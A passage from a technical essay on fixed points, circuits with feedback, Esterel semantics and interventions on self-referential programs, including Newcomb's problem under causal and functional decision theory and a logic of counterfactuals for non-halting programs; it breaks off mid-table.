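The truth order leaves out ⊥ and puts 0 (false) below 1 (true), whereas the information order doesn't rank 0 and 1 against each other. Under the truth order, the least solution of x = x is 0, so "p because p" is false rather than undefined.

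Logic programs follow this convention. A logic program is a list of rules such as "the road is wet if it rains". *Causal Graph Justifications of Logic Programs* (Cabalar, Fandinno and Fink, 2014) describes the usual reading, in which a statement is true if it can be derived from the rules and false otherwise.

*How Rules Represent Causal Knowledge* (Rückschloß and Weitkämper, 2025) applies this reading to causal models with cycles. In its example, a house is on fire if a fire starts there or if the house next door is on fire. If no fire starts in either of two neighbouring houses, the structural equations still have two solutions, one with no fire and one with both houses on fire, each because of the other. Every fire in the second solution has a cause, but houses don't catch fire merely because each could ignite the other.

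Rückschloß and Weitkämper exclude the second solution by requiring every explanation to begin with external premises, whose causes lie outside the model. External premises include whether a house starts burning and every negative statement, so the absence of a fire needs no explanation. The formal test is whether any true statements support only one another. A non-empty set of true statements is unfounded if every rule that could establish one of them either has a condition that fails or relies on a member of the set. The two fires form an unfounded set because the rules about starting to burn have conditions that fail, and the other two rules each rely on one of the fires. A solution with no unfounded set is a stable model. Rückschloß and Weitkämper prove that the stable models are exactly the solutions in which every true statement has an explanation from external premises.

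*How Artificial Intelligence Leads to Knowledge Why* (Eelink, Rückschloß and Weitkämper, 2025) traces the principle to Aristotle's *Posterior Analytics*, where he argues that neither circular nor infinite chains can explain anything. These two kinds of chain match the two ways of running forever that Rosendahl separates.

Weitkämper (2026), in *Logic Programming Semantics for Causal Processes*, gives a different reason for choosing the stable model, based on how a system changes over time. Weitkämper proves that if no rule contains "not" and every statement starts out false, a process that keeps applying the rules settles in the stable model, whatever order it updates the statements in. From another starting point, it may settle in another solution. If both houses are already burning when the process begins, both go on burning. If only one is burning and both update together, the fire alternates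 between the houses and the process never settles. On this account, choosing the least solution amounts to assuming that the system began in its neutral state and nothing has disturbed it since.

Negation causes more trouble in the truth order. It turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0, so it isn't monotone in this order, and x = not x has no solution. Rückschloß and Weitkämper give the example of a farm. Pests survive if it is hot, and surviving pests infest the field if there is no toxin. The farmer applies toxin if there are pests in the field, unless the farmer is ecological. If it is hot and the farmer isn't ecological, the field has pests exactly when there is no toxin, and toxin exactly when there are pests. No stable model exists in this case, so the program implies that it can't be hot when the farmer isn't ecological. But whether the farmer is ecological doesn't affect the weather, so Rückschloß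 and Weitkämper restrict their causal reading to programs that avoid such inferences. These include all stratified programs, in which no cycle passes through a "not".

The restriction is unnecessary under the information order, because negation is monotone there. The least fixed point for the farm makes "hot" true and leaves only "pests" and "toxin" undefined. Weitkämper also suggests a three-valued semantics for processes in which some statements settle while others oscillate.

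The truth order has a deeper problem when applied to an agent's choice, because neither one-boxing nor two-boxing is a reasonable default in the way "no fire" is. We can describe the agent that follows the prediction with the statement "the agent one-boxes". This statement holds if the predictor expects one-boxing, and the predictor expects one-boxing if the agent one-boxes. The least solution makes the statement false, so the agent takes both boxes. If we instead use the statement "the agent two-boxes", the least solution makes that false, so the agent takes only the opaque box. The agent's action therefore depends on which statement we choose, even though the program is the same. If we use both statements, with no rule that one of them must hold, both are false and the agent has no action, which is ⊥ under another description.

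Some causal logics don't favour falsity in this way. In McCain and Turner's causal theories, falsity needs a cause just as truth does. *CP-logic* (Vennekens, Denecker and Bruynooghe, 2009) contrasts this with its own approach, which assumes an initial state that events then change. McCain and Turner's approach seems fairer to two actions of equal standing, but *CP-logic* points out that it can't represent cyclic causes directly, and those are the subject here.

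The following table compares the rules on one-bit equations, with "or" following Kleene's three-valued rules:

| Equation | Classical solutions | Least fixed point | Optimal fixed point | Stable model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x = x | 0 and 1 | ⊥ | ⊥ | 0 |
| x = not x | none | ⊥ | ⊥ | none |
| x = x or not x | 1 | ⊥ | 1 | none |
| x = 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In the third row, x = 1 is not a stable model because one rule derives x only from x itself, and the other requires "not x", which is false.

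### Circuits with feedback

Engineers meet these equations when they feed a circuit's output back into its input. Feedback can save components, and Gange, Horsfall and colleagues, in *Four-Valued Reasoning and Cyclic Circuits*, describe an adder from a 1951 Harvard compendium that uses it. The adder has four columns. The carry out of each column is the majority value among the two input bits and the carry from the previous column, and the last carry feeds back into the first column. If the two input bits differ in every column, each majority equals the incoming carry, so the four carries copy one another in a ring. The ring is stable with every carry at 0, which gives the output 1111, and with every carry at 1, which gives 0000. The result depends on the earlier state of the wires. (In this adder's number system both patterns stand for zero, so the ambiguity may do no harm.)

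A smaller circuit from the same paper can negate itself:

h = not (x and (y or h))

When x = 1 and y = 0, the equation reduces to h = not h, and the output oscillates. The output is steady for the other three inputs. It is 1 when x = 0, and 0 when x and y are both 1.

The standard test for such circuits, ternary analysis, sets every internal wire to ⊥ and pushes the input values through the gates until nothing changes. This is Kleene's iteration applied to the circuit's equations. An OR gate gives 1 as soon as either input is 1, even if the other is still ⊥, like the "parallel or" that PCF can't express. The circuit passes if its outputs end up as 0 or 1 for every combination of input values.

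Ternary analysis rejects a circuit version of either(), although the equation has exactly one classical solution. Physical delays show why. Suppose an OR gate receives its own earlier output by two paths, one direct path that takes three ticks of a clock and one through an inverter that takes a single tick. The output at time t is then

x(t) = x(t − 3) or not x(t − 1)

A steady output of 1 satisfies this, but so does the endless pattern 0, 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, .... Each 0 arrives by the direct path three ticks later, just as the inverter turns the latest 1 into a 0, so the gate receives two 0s and outputs another. Gange and colleagues trace a similar failure in a circuit that Kautz proposed as a component of the adder. For one input, the circuit has a single stable state, but it can oscillate forever instead if one of its inverters is slow enough.

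Suppose each component responds to a steady input within some maximum time, but earlier inputs may still affect its output until then. Gange and colleagues report that, under this delay model, a circuit passes ternary analysis if and only if its signals settle to a unique value within a bounded time, whatever the actual delays are. So a value of ⊥ means that some pattern of delays allowed by the model can prevent the circuit from settling.

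The result depends on the delay model. Gange and colleagues show a circuit that fails ternary analysis but settles from every starting state under a less strict model, in which components have no memory of earlier inputs. The least fixed point leaves some of this circuit's signals undefined, which is too conservative under that model.

### Why Esterel rejects programs with an undefined signal

Esterel is a programming language for controllers that react to signals. According to Berry and Rieg (2019), in *Towards Coq-verified Esterel Semantics and Compiling*, it dates from 1983, and engineers have used it and related languages in aircraft, trains and nuclear plants. An Esterel program runs in a series of instants. In each instant a signal is either present or absent, and every part of the program sees the same status. The statement "emit s" makes s present, and a local or output signal that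 no statement emits is absent. Since emission takes no time, a program can test a signal and emit it in the same instant, as in these programs, which Mousavi (2010), in *Causality in the Semantics of Esterel*, discusses:

```
P1:  if s then emit s else nothing end
P2:  if s then nothing else emit s end
P3:  if s then emit s else emit s end
```

P1, P2 and P3 correspond to copy, negate and either(), in that order. An assignment of statuses is coherent if the program emits exactly the signals that are present. P1 has two coherent assignments, P2 has none, and P3 has one, in which s is present.

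Esterel's logical semantics accepts a program if it has exactly one coherent assignment, so it rejects P1 and P2 and accepts P3. The constructive semantics, which the compiler uses, is stricter. For each signal, it requires a proof either that the program must emit the signal or that it cannot, and the proof may not assume the signal's own status. P3 fails because both its emit statements wait for a test of s.

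Berry and Rieg explain that the logical semantics accepts some programs whose results are unique "just by chance". One of Mousavi's examples shows what this can mean. With the signals renamed a and b, it runs two statements in parallel:

```
if a then emit a else nothing end
||
if a then (if b then nothing else emit b end) else nothing end
```

The first statement is a copy, so taken alone it allows a to be present or absent. If a is present, b negates itself and has no coherent status. If a is absent, b is absent too and the program is coherent. The logical semantics therefore makes a absent, but only because its presence would cause a contradiction in b, which depends on a and has no influence on it. The constructive semantics rejects the program.

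The optimal fixed point avoids the mistake of accepting any unique classical solution. In three-valued logic, the equations a = a and b = (a and not b) have three solutions (a, b): (⊥, ⊥), (0, 0) and (1, ⊥). The last two disagree about a, so only (⊥, ⊥) is generally consistent. A rule that accepts any unique classical solution sets a to 0 because it ignores the solution in which a is 1 and b is undefined. A rule that assigns more values than the least fixed point should therefore compare all the three-valued solutions, not just the classical ones.

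The order of the statements also matters in Esterel. Another of Mousavi's programs first tests a signal and then emits it unconditionally:

```
if a then emit b else nothing end; emit a
```

The only coherent assignment has both signals present, but the constructive semantics rejects it. The program can't reach "emit a" until it has finished the test, and the test depends on the status of a. The program "my output or 1" fails for the same reason when a computer evaluates "or" from left to right.

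The constructive semantics rejects some programs that the logical one accepts, but the two agree on every program that the constructive semantics accepts. Mousavi derives this agreement from a theorem about proofs, and there is a corresponding fact about least fixed points. If a least fixed point contains no ⊥, nothing lies above it in the information order. Every solution must equal it or lie above it, so it is the only solution.

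PCF and Esterel both use the least fixed point, but they treat ⊥ differently. In PCF, ⊥ is the value of a legitimate program that runs forever. An Esterel compiler treats an undefined signal as a fault and rejects the program. An engineer can rewrite a rejected controller, but rejecting Marion doesn't answer the question of what Marion would do.

### A fourth value

Gange and colleagues argue that three values are too few for designing circuits. Engineers have used the third value for oscillation, for instability and for inputs whose output doesn't matter. Gange and colleagues therefore add a fourth value, ⊤, above 0 and 1 in the information order. They use ⊥ for undefined behaviour, when a circuit fails to settle. Scott and Strachey had called their top value "overdefined", but here ⊤ means underspecified behaviour, when the designer will accept any output.

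The permission is useful in designing a digital clock display, for example. Four input bits have sixteen combinations, and the decoder for one digit needs only ten of them. Marking the other six ⊤ lets the designer choose whichever outputs for them make the circuit smallest. For one segment of the display, Gange and colleagues save two AND gates and two inverters.

A circuit implements a specification if it gives the required output wherever the specification has 0 or 1. Where the specification has ⊤, the circuit may do anything, including oscillate. The circuit h = not (x and (y or h)) therefore implements the following specification, even though it doesn't settle for one of the inputs:

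| x | y | Specification | Output of h |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | ⊤ | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | ⊤ | ⊥ |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Ternary analysis alone would reject h. With the fourth value, an engineer can accept a circuit that contains a paradox if nobody needs its output there.

In the calculations, each wire has two conditions, one for having the value 1 and one for having the value 0. Both start as false, which represents ⊥. If only one becomes true, the wire has an ordinary value, and if both do, it has the value ⊤. The earlier description of the agent by two separate statements, "one-boxes" and "two-boxes", used the same encoding. The information order on the four values is the truth order applied to each condition, so neither 0 nor 1 is the default.

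Both copy() and negate() have ⊥ as their least solution and ⊤ as their greatest, because four-valued negation swaps 0 and 1 but leaves ⊥ and ⊤ unchanged. The fourth value therefore doesn't help separate the two programs, and we can't read ⊤ as meaning that either answer would fit and ⊥ as meaning that neither would. The programs differ only in whether 0 and 1 are also solutions. To find that out, someone has to substitute 0 and then 1 for the inner call and check the result, which neither program does when it runs.

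## What does it mean to intervene on a program that calls itself?

Substituting a value for a program's inner call is an intervention because it fixes what one part of the program returns and leaves the rest unchanged. If we substitute 0 for the inner call, copy() returns 0 and negate() returns 1, although both have the value ⊥ without the intervention. So we need the function f or the program's text, not just the value ⊥, to work out what a program would return under an intervention.

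We can find the result of an intervention by altering the equations and solving them, as in Pearl's causal models, or by altering the program and running it. Both methods give the same answers for copy() and negate() with a fixed inner call, but in some other cases their answers differ.

### Solving equations and running programs

Icard, in *From Programs to Causal Models* (2017), defines exactly what it means to alter a program and run it. Icard treats a program as a Turing machine, an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape, and uses the tape to store the program's variables. To intervene, we choose some variables and a value for each, and then rewrite the program in two ways:

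1. New instructions at the start set the chosen variables to the chosen values.
2. A check before every instruction finds out whether it would write to a chosen variable. If so, the program carries out the rest of the instruction but leaves the variable's value alone.

The chosen variables then keep their values until the program stops, whatever the original code would have written to them.

In Icard's example, Alf has two neighbours, Bea and Cam. Each would help Alf if he were in trouble, unless the other was already helping. Each looks once to see whether the other is on the way, and if not, gets ready and goes without looking again. In the program, A means that Alf is in trouble, B and C mean that Bea and Cam go to help, and D and E mean that they intend to. All five variables start at 0.

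```
if A == 1 and C == 0: D = 1
if A == 1 and B == 0: E = 1
B = D
C = E
```

If we hold A at 1, C is 0 when the first line runs, so D is set to 1, and B is 0 when the second line runs, so E is set to 1. The last two lines then set B and C to 1, so both neighbours go. If we hold both A and B at 1, B is already 1 when the second line runs, so E stays at 0 and Cam stays at home. B ends up as 1 in both runs, so holding a variable at the value it would have reached anyway has changed the result. This happens because B is now 1 when Cam looks.

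Equations that have exactly one solution under every intervention can't behave like this. Suppose setting A = 1 gives a solution with B = 1 and C = 1. If we then fix B at 1 as well, that solution still satisfies the remaining equations, so C must still be 1. Causal modellers call this rule composition. Icard points out that structural equations can agree with both runs of the program only if they represent time explicitly.

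Suppose we ignore time and read the program as four simultaneous equations: D = (A and not C), E = (A and not B), B = D and C = E. With A = 1, they reduce to B = not C and C = not B. The three ways of finding an answer then give three different results:

| Held fixed | Running the program | Classical solutions | Least fixed point |
|---|---|---|---|
| A = 1 | B = 1, C = 1 | B = 1, C = 0 or B = 0, C = 1 | B = ⊥, C = ⊥ |
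| A = 1, B = 1 | C = 0 | C = 0 | C = 0 |

Each result in the first row is right for a different kind of neighbour. Bea and Cam both go if each looks only once. If they keep watching and adjusting until neither wants to change, exactly one may end up going. If each must know the other's final decision before deciding, neither ever decides. This last case resembles an agent and a predictor that run each other.

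Ibeling and Icard (2019), in *On Open-Universe Causal Reasoning*, prove that solving and running are equivalent for a large class of models. Their equations give every variable a time, which is a whole number, and each equation may use only variables with earlier times. A computer must also be able to evaluate all the equations. The programs must meet four conditions:

- The program writes each variable at most once.
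- Holding a variable at the value it would have had anyway changes nothing else.
- There is a way to assign times to the variables so that each one influences only later ones.
- The program eventually writes every variable, and still does so under any intervention that a computer can carry out.

Every set of equations of this kind has a program of this kind that gives the same values under every computable intervention, and every program of this kind has a matching set of equations. Alf's program is outside the class because it breaks the second condition and because B and C influence each other.

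The proof constructs the matching program with recursion. To compute a variable, the program first calls itself on the earlier variables that the variable's equation needs. The times fall with every call and can't fall below zero, so the recursion stops, as factorial does at its base case. Conversely, we can recover a variable's equation by holding all the other variables fixed and running the program until it writes that one.

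Copy() has no such times. Let x₀ be the output of the outermost call, x₁ the output of the call inside it, and so on. Then x₀ = x₁, x₁ = x₂, and so on without end. Since x₁ influences x₀, x₁ must have an earlier time than x₀. Likewise, x₂ must have an earlier time than x₁, so the times would have to decrease forever. Ibeling and Icard use a chain of this form in another proof. They show that any finite part of it fits their conditions but the whole chain doesn't. They also consider a wider class of programs that may "crash" under some interventions. Every set of equations in the corresponding wider class still has a matching program, but some of these programs have no matching equations.

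Plotkin's adequacy theorem implies that running a PCF program agrees with taking the least solution of its equations. This still holds after we replace part of the program with a constant, because the result is another PCF program. PCF has no assignments, so no part of a program can read a variable too early, the way Cam does. If we look for classical solutions instead of the least one, running the program and solving its equations can still disagree, as they do for copy() when nobody intervenes.

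### A recursive program as an infinite graph

More generally, a recursive program is a causal graph that repeats forever, like the chain of variables for copy(). In the graph for factorial, each call is a group of nodes for the input n, the test n == 0, the next call's result and the call's own result. The next call is another copy of the same group. The graph is infinite even for factorial(3), but the answer depends on only part of it, because the copy with input 0 returns 1 whatever the copies below it contain.

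We can intervene on this graph as on any other. To find out what factorial(5) would return if factorial(3) were 11, we set the result of the copy with input 3 to 11 and work upwards. Factorial(4) becomes 4 × 11 = 44 and factorial(5) becomes 5 × 44 = 220, instead of 120.

The question is less clear when a program makes the same call twice. The Fibonacci program returns 0 for input 0, 1 for input 1, and otherwise fib(n − 1) + fib(n − 2). To compute fib(5), which is 5, the program runs fib(3) twice, once directly and once inside fib(4). "What if fib(3) were 10?" could mean that one of these calls returns 10 instead of 2, which would make fib(5) 13, or that both do, which would make it 21.

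In copy() and negate(), all calls are identical. If we set one call's output to 0, every call above it gets a value and every call below it stays at ⊥. In copy(), the outermost call then returns 0, however deep the altered call is. In negate(), the result depends on the depth. Setting the first inner call to 0 makes the program return 1, but setting the second inner call to 0 makes the first return 1 and the program return 0. If we set every call to 0, that includes the outermost one, so both programs return 0.

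### How OmegaC changes a definition

Tavares, Koppel and colleagues (2021), in *A Language for Counterfactual Generative Models*, build interventions into a programming language called OmegaC. The expression y | do(x → −1) means the value that y would have had if the definition of x had been −1. One of their examples is this short program:

```
let x = 0
let y = x + 1
y + (y | do(x → -1))
```

Most languages use eager evaluation, which computes a variable's value as soon as the program reaches its definition. When an eager program reaches the last line, it has already stored y as the number 1, with no record that x was involved, so changing x at that point doesn't change y.

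OmegaC evaluates definitions lazily. For y, it stores a closure, which contains the expression x + 1 and the definitions in effect when the program defined y. The do operator copies the current definitions and replaces x with −1 wherever it occurs, including inside every closure. The program then computes y from the altered copy and gets −1 + 1 = 0. The first y in the last line still uses the original definitions, so its value is 1, and the whole expression equals 1 + 0 = 1.

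Because `do` works on a copy, a program can use both the actual and the counterfactual value. Pearl's models achieve this with a twin network, which duplicates the model and alters one copy while both share the same background facts. *Efficient Counterfactual Reasoning in ProbLog via Single World Intervention Programs* (2026) describes how to similarly duplicate a program in ProbLog, a probabilistic logic language, with the evidence in one copy and the intervention in the other.

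*Dynamic Scope + Laziness = Counterfactuals* (Koppel, Solar-Lezama and colleagues, 2021) describes do as a combination of laziness with dynamic scope, a rule under which a name refers to whatever definition is current when the program uses it. The paper also proves that do isn't just shorthand for other operations, by comparing two expressions that are interchangeable in every program without do. Both build a function that returns the value of p, but one looks p up when the function is called, while the other looks it up in advance and stores the result. If the program uses do to change p after building the function but before calling it, the two return different values. An intervention can therefore distinguish programs that always give the same results without one.

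In OmegaC, the two ways of intervening in Newcomb's problem differ only in which name we change. Suppose a program defines agent as 1, and defines both prediction and act as agent. Then do(agent → 2) changes both the prediction and the act, while do(act → 2) changes only the act.

In OmegaC, `do` can't intervene on every value. OmegaC computes a function's arguments before it runs the function, so a `do` inside the function can't change how those arguments were computed. A `do` also can't replace an unnamed part of an expression, such as `x + 2` in `2 × (x + 2)`, so a programmer who wants to intervene on one particular call to `agent()` must first give that call's result a name.

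The language's formal rules don't cover self-simulating programs. The closure stored for a definition doesn't include the name being defined, and Tavares and colleagues note that this prohibits recursive definitions. Yet two of their examples are recursive, each with a base case. One solves an equation for a patient's blood glucose step by step, and the other generates a random number digit by digit. The full language evidently allows recursion, but the formal rules don't specify how `do` acts on a definition that refers to itself.

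Intervening on recursion can also change which random draw a later step uses, as the digit program shows. The program uses one draw for each of five digits, then multiplies the resulting number by a sixth draw. If we change the number of digits to four, it multiplies by the fifth draw, which used to be a digit. OmegaC can avoid this by labelling each draw with its place in the program and the number of earlier draws made there. An intervention that changes how many calls a program makes needs a rule like this to match the calls in the altered run with those in the actual one.

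OmegaC also has a value written ⊥, but it marks a failed condition, not an endless run. In one example, a player picks 1, the computer draws a whole number from 0 to 6, and the player wins if the two differ by at most 1. The program computes the chance that a player who lost would have won by picking 4. Draws of 0, 1 and 2 fail the condition that the player lost, so they give ⊥ and are discarded. Of the remaining draws, 3, 4 and 5 would win and 6 would lose, so the chance is 3/4. The program can discard a draw only if it finishes running on that draw and returns ⊥. If some draw made the program run forever, this rule wouldn't exclude it, and the program could select that draw and never return.

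### Where to intervene in Newcomb's problem

When Newcomb's problem is written as a program, agent() is called in two places, in world() for the act and in predictor() for the prediction. We can replace the agent's output in both places or in only one. The table below gives the payoffs for three agents: one whose code is "return 1", one that runs the predictor and does what it predicts, and Marion, who runs the predictor and does the opposite.

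| Intervention | "return 1" | Follows the prediction | Marion |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $1,000,000 | ⊥ | ⊥ |
| Both calls return 1 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Both calls return 2 | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Only the call in world() returns 1 | $1,000,000 | ⊥ | ⊥ |
| Only the call in world() returns 2 | $1,001,000 | ⊥ | ⊥ |
| Only the call in predictor() returns 1 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
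| Only the call in predictor() returns 2 | $0 | $1,000 | $0 |

Intervening at every call site replaces both calls, which removes the self-reference. None of the agent's code runs, so the program always halts and the payoffs are the same for all three agents.

Functional decision theory, which Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, propose as a rival to causal decision theory, asks what would happen under this kind of intervention. They explain the difference between the theories with the philosophical distinction between a type and its tokens. The word "banana" contains three types of letter but six tokens, because "a" occurs three times and "n" twice. A causal decision theorist intervenes on one token, the act that the agent is about to perform. A functional decision theorist intervenes on the type, which is the output of the agent's decision function wherever anything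 computes it. In symbols, the two theories choose the action a that maximises

- causal: E(V | do(ACT = a))
- functional: E(V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a))

Here E(V | ...) is the expected payoff, P is the agent's probabilities, G is a graph of what depends on what, x is what the agent has observed, and FDT(P, G, x) is the output of the decision function on those inputs. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, intervening on the function's output gives one-boxing an expected payoff of $990,000 and two-boxing $11,000. Intervening on the act instead gives two-boxing an expected payoff $1,000 higher than one-boxing, the same difference as with a perfect predictor.

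The functional formula refers to itself, since the agent evaluating it uses a model with a variable for its own output. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that this is harmless, because the model can include the variable without the agent knowing its value. The agent sets the variable to each action in turn and never has to run itself to find out what it will do.

It is harder to find everything that depends on the function. *Towards a New Decision Theory* treats the world as a program and has the agent search it for every call to the agent's program with the same input. This is easy when the calls are labelled agent(), but a predictor might contain the agent's code under another name or inside an interpreter. Icard proves a related limit for variables. If one variable directly influences another, a search through pairs of interventions will eventually show it, but no algorithm can decide in every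 case whether it does. Yudkowsky and Soares assume that the agent has the right graph, and say that how to get one is perhaps the largest open problem for their theory.

If an intervention misses a copy of the agent, the program can still loop forever. Suppose the agent follows the prediction, and the predictor runs a renamed copy of the agent. If we replace only the calls labelled agent(), the copy still runs the predictor, which runs the copy again, and world() never returns.

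The causal decision theorist's intervention replaces only the call in world(), so the predictor still runs the original agent. This works if the agent's code is "return 1". But if the agent runs the predictor, the prediction is still ⊥, so the contents of the box and the payoff are also ⊥, whichever act we substitute. We then can't compare the payoffs of two-boxing and one-boxing, because neither is an amount of money.

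Replacing only the call in predictor() always gives an answer here, because the loop passes through that call and one replacement is enough to cut it. The predictor returns the number we chose, the agent reads it, and both finish. A replacement outside the loop would leave it running, and the result would still be ⊥. But replacing the call in predictor() also means the prediction can be wrong. If the replaced call returns 1, the predictor fills the box, and Marion takes both boxes and gets $1,001,000.

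**Somewhere else in the program.** An intervention can also make a halting program run forever, even if the program never calls itself:

```
countdown():
    n = 5
    while n > 0:
        n = n - 1
    return n
```

Without intervention, the program counts n down from 5 to 0 and returns 0. Under Icard's definition, holding n at 3 makes the program ignore the line that sets n to 5 and every later subtraction, so the test n > 0 always succeeds and the loop never ends. If we instead set n to 3 once, partway through the run, and let later writes take effect, the program still counts down to 0. The fourth of Ibeling and Icard's conditions for programs excludes ones like this, which halt without intervention but not under every intervention.

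An intervention can make a recursive program run forever by removing its base case. If we make the test n == 0 always fail, factorial(3) continues to −1, −2 and so on. An intervention can also supply a base case, so that a call that would have run forever returns. Normally factorial(−1) never returns, but if we set the result of factorial(−3) to 1, then factorial(−2) is −2 × 1 = −2 and factorial(−1) is −1 × −2 = 2.

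In a program without assignments, monotonicity guarantees that replacing a part whose value is ⊥ with an ordinary value can create an answer but can't destroy or change one. This guarantee doesn't cover replacing one ordinary value with another. For example, changing factorial's input from 3 to −1 changes the answer from 6 to ⊥.

In a program that uses chance, an intervention can change the probability that the program halts or only delay halting. Icard describes a race in which a tortoise starts one step ahead of a hare and moves one step per tick. At each tick, the hare has a 1/4 chance of jumping between one and seven steps, and the program stops when it catches up. The hare also averages one step per tick, and it catches up with probability 1. If the tortoise is even slightly faster, there is a nonzero probability that the program never stops. Icard also considers one run in which the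 hare jumps one step at time 1 and catches up at time 3. If we hold the hare's position at time 1 at 0 and keep its other jumps the same, it is still one step behind at time 3 and has a 3/14 chance of catching up at time 4.

### Could the agent have had different code?

A programmer can easily replace a program's output, but what that replacement means is philosophically puzzling. *Controlling Constant Programs* points out that world() has no parameters, so its code completely determines its output. Likewise, if an agent's code, A, returns 1 on a given input, a world in which the same code returns 2 on that input is logically impossible, and in ordinary logic anything follows from a contradiction. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that their theory requires reasoning about such worlds and that nobody has a satisfactory account of how to do it. They regard the difficulty as technical, since mathematicians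 reason sensibly about the consequences of unproved claims that may turn out to be contradictory.

A participant in an online debate about the problem proposed a simpler answer. In the imagined world, the agent's code is A′, a program exactly like A except that it returns 2 in this situation. Since A′ would return 2, nothing impossible has to happen. *On Functional Decision Theory*, a critical response to Yudkowsky and Soares, similarly suggests that the agent could suppose "I am the kind of agent who chooses" a certain option. This is an ordinary supposition because such agents are possible, even if they don't follow functional decision theory.

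Yudkowsky and Soares had considered a version of this idea, in which the agent asks what would happen if it used a different decision function. They objected that this doesn't help with Newcomb's problem, because the predictor predicts the function the agent actually uses. To keep the prediction in line with the act, the agent must also imagine that the predictor responds as if that function had behaved differently.

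Editing the code avoids the contradiction, because we can replace A with A′, run the result and get an answer without supposing that A returns anything other than what it does. But as Yudkowsky and Soares point out, supposing different code doesn't settle which copies of A to change. If we change only the agent's copy, the predictor still runs A and we have the causal decision theorist's intervention, whereas changing the predictor's copy too gives the functional decision theorist's. Identical programs must give identical outputs, but this doesn't imply that changing one copy should change the others.

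Another objection in the same debate was that if an agent had different code, something about the process that produced the code must have been different too. An agent that accepts this has to imagine different programmers or a different history, and the most plausible history that leads to A′ may be very unlike the real one. An intervention in Pearl's sense avoids this by cutting the link between the code and its causes. The imagined world then has programmers who wrote A and a machine that runs A′, which is odd but not contradictory.

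Changing the code can also have effects that changing the output doesn't. One of the early programs for the prisoner's dilemma cooperates only with exact copies of itself. If we rewrite one player's code as A′, the two texts no longer match, so the opponent defects whichever move A′ makes. The opponent's move changes because we edited the text, not because of the move we wanted to consider.

Self-simulating agents raise a further problem, because A doesn't return anything. For an agent that returns an answer, we can make A′ by changing only the last step. This doesn't work for the agent that follows the prediction. If we change both of its return statements to "return 2" and put the new code everywhere, the agent still runs the predictor first, the predictor still runs the agent, and neither reaches a return statement. To get an A′ that returns 2, we also have to remove the call to the predictor,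 so A′ differs from A in how it decides as well as in what it returns.

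## If the altered program never halts, is the counterfactual true, false or neither?

We can test the claim "if A were the case, B would be" by intervening to make A hold, running the altered program and checking B when it halts. But the altered program may never halt. For example, holding n at 3 keeps countdown() in its loop forever, so n never has a final value. Is it then true that the program would have ended with n = 0?

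In *On the Conditional Logic of Simulation Models*, Ibeling and Icard (2018) developed a logic of such claims that allows for programs that never halt. Their programs are Turing machines whose variables are bits, though they note that other discrete values would give the same logic. The machines may also be nondeterministic, meaning the rules sometimes permit more than one next step, so one machine can have many possible runs.

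### Every halting run, or some halting run

Let α be a list of variables to hold fixed, with a value for each. The logic has two conditionals:

- [α]B, read "box", is true if every halting run of the altered program ends with B true.
- ⟨α⟩B, read "diamond", is true if at least one halting run of the altered program ends with B true.

Each can replace the other, as "every" and "some" can in ordinary logic, because ⟨α⟩B means the same as "not [α] not-B".

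A deterministic program has only one run. If that run halts, box and diamond agree. If it never halts, there are no halting runs at all. A claim about every member of an empty collection is true, since the collection contains no counterexample, and a claim that some member has a property is false. So every box conditional is true and every diamond conditional is false:

| Altered program | [α]B | [α] not-B | ⟨α⟩B | ⟨α⟩ not-B |
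|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halts with B true | true | false | true | false |
| Halts with B false | false | true | false | true |
| Never halts | true | true | false | false |

If n is held at 3, countdown() never halts, so under the box reading it is true that the program would end with n = 0, that it would end with n = 3, and that it would end with n equal to both. Under the diamond reading all three claims are false, including the claim that n would be 3 if it were held at 3. In Ibeling and Icard's logic, [α]α is an axiom, but ⟨α⟩α fails whenever the altered program has no halting run.

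The last row also fits the circuit designers' encoding, which gives a wire one condition for the value 1 and another for the value 0. If we treat "would end with B" and "would end with not-B" as these conditions, diamond makes both false, which encodes ⊥, and box makes both true, which encodes ⊤.

Ibeling and Icard loosely read [α]B as "if α were true, then B would be true". In 2017, however, Icard had explained the plain conditional as a test of whether the altered program "halts with the consequent true", which is the diamond reading. The two readings agree whenever a deterministic program halts under the intervention, but if it loops, every conditional is true on the first reading and false on the second.

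Later work uses the stricter reading. *Causal Modeling with Probabilistic Simulation Models* (Ibeling 2018) takes diamond as the basic conditional for programs that toss coins. Ibeling and Icard (2019) return to the box symbol but require a solution to exist in which B holds. The extra requirement makes no difference there, because every model they consider has exactly one solution under each computable intervention.

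Box and diamond can also describe equations. Halpern, in *Axiomatizing Causal Reasoning*, reads box as "in every solution of the altered equations" and diamond as "in some solution", and notes that a box formula is trivially true when there are no solutions. The equations for the agent that follows the prediction, with bits for the two choices, are also one of Halpern's examples. They have two solutions, while Marion's have none. Without any intervention, the claim that the agent's output is 1 comes out as follows:

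| Agent | Every solution | Some solution | Every halting run | Some halting run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the prediction | false | true | true | false |
| Marion | true | false | true | false |

We can tell the two agents apart by solving the equations but not by running the programs. If a box is true of everything, Halpern takes this to mean that the equations contradict each other, while Ibeling and Icard take it to mean only that the program never halts.

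### The axioms for determinism and halting

All versions of the 2018 logic include ordinary propositional logic and the axiom [α]α. They also let us reason inside a box: if [α]B holds and `[α](B → C)` holds, then so does [α]C. Two further axioms are optional:

- F: ⟨α⟩B → [α]B
- D: [α]B → ⟨α⟩B

F holds for deterministic programs because they have at most one halting run, so if B is true after one halting run, it is true after all of them. If the program loops, ⟨α⟩B is false and F holds trivially. Substituting the definition of the diamond into F gives "[α]B or [α] not-B", which logicians call conditional excluded middle. The same substitution in D gives "not both [α]B and [α] not-B". So F ensures that at least one of the two opposite counterfactuals is true, and D ensures that at most one is.

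A deterministic program satisfies D under an intervention if and only if its value under that intervention isn't ⊥. If B is something that can't be false, such as "X is 0 or X is 1", then [α]B is true whatever the program does, so D implies ⟨α⟩B, which requires a halting run. Conversely, if there is a halting run, then anything true of every halting run is true of that one, so D holds. For a nondeterministic program, D is weaker, because one halting run is enough to satisfy it even if other runs go on forever.

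Adding neither axiom, one of them or both gives four systems, for four classes of programs:

| Class of programs | Axioms added | Can [α]B and [α] not-B both be true? |
|---|---|---|
| All programs | none | yes |
| Deterministic | F | yes |
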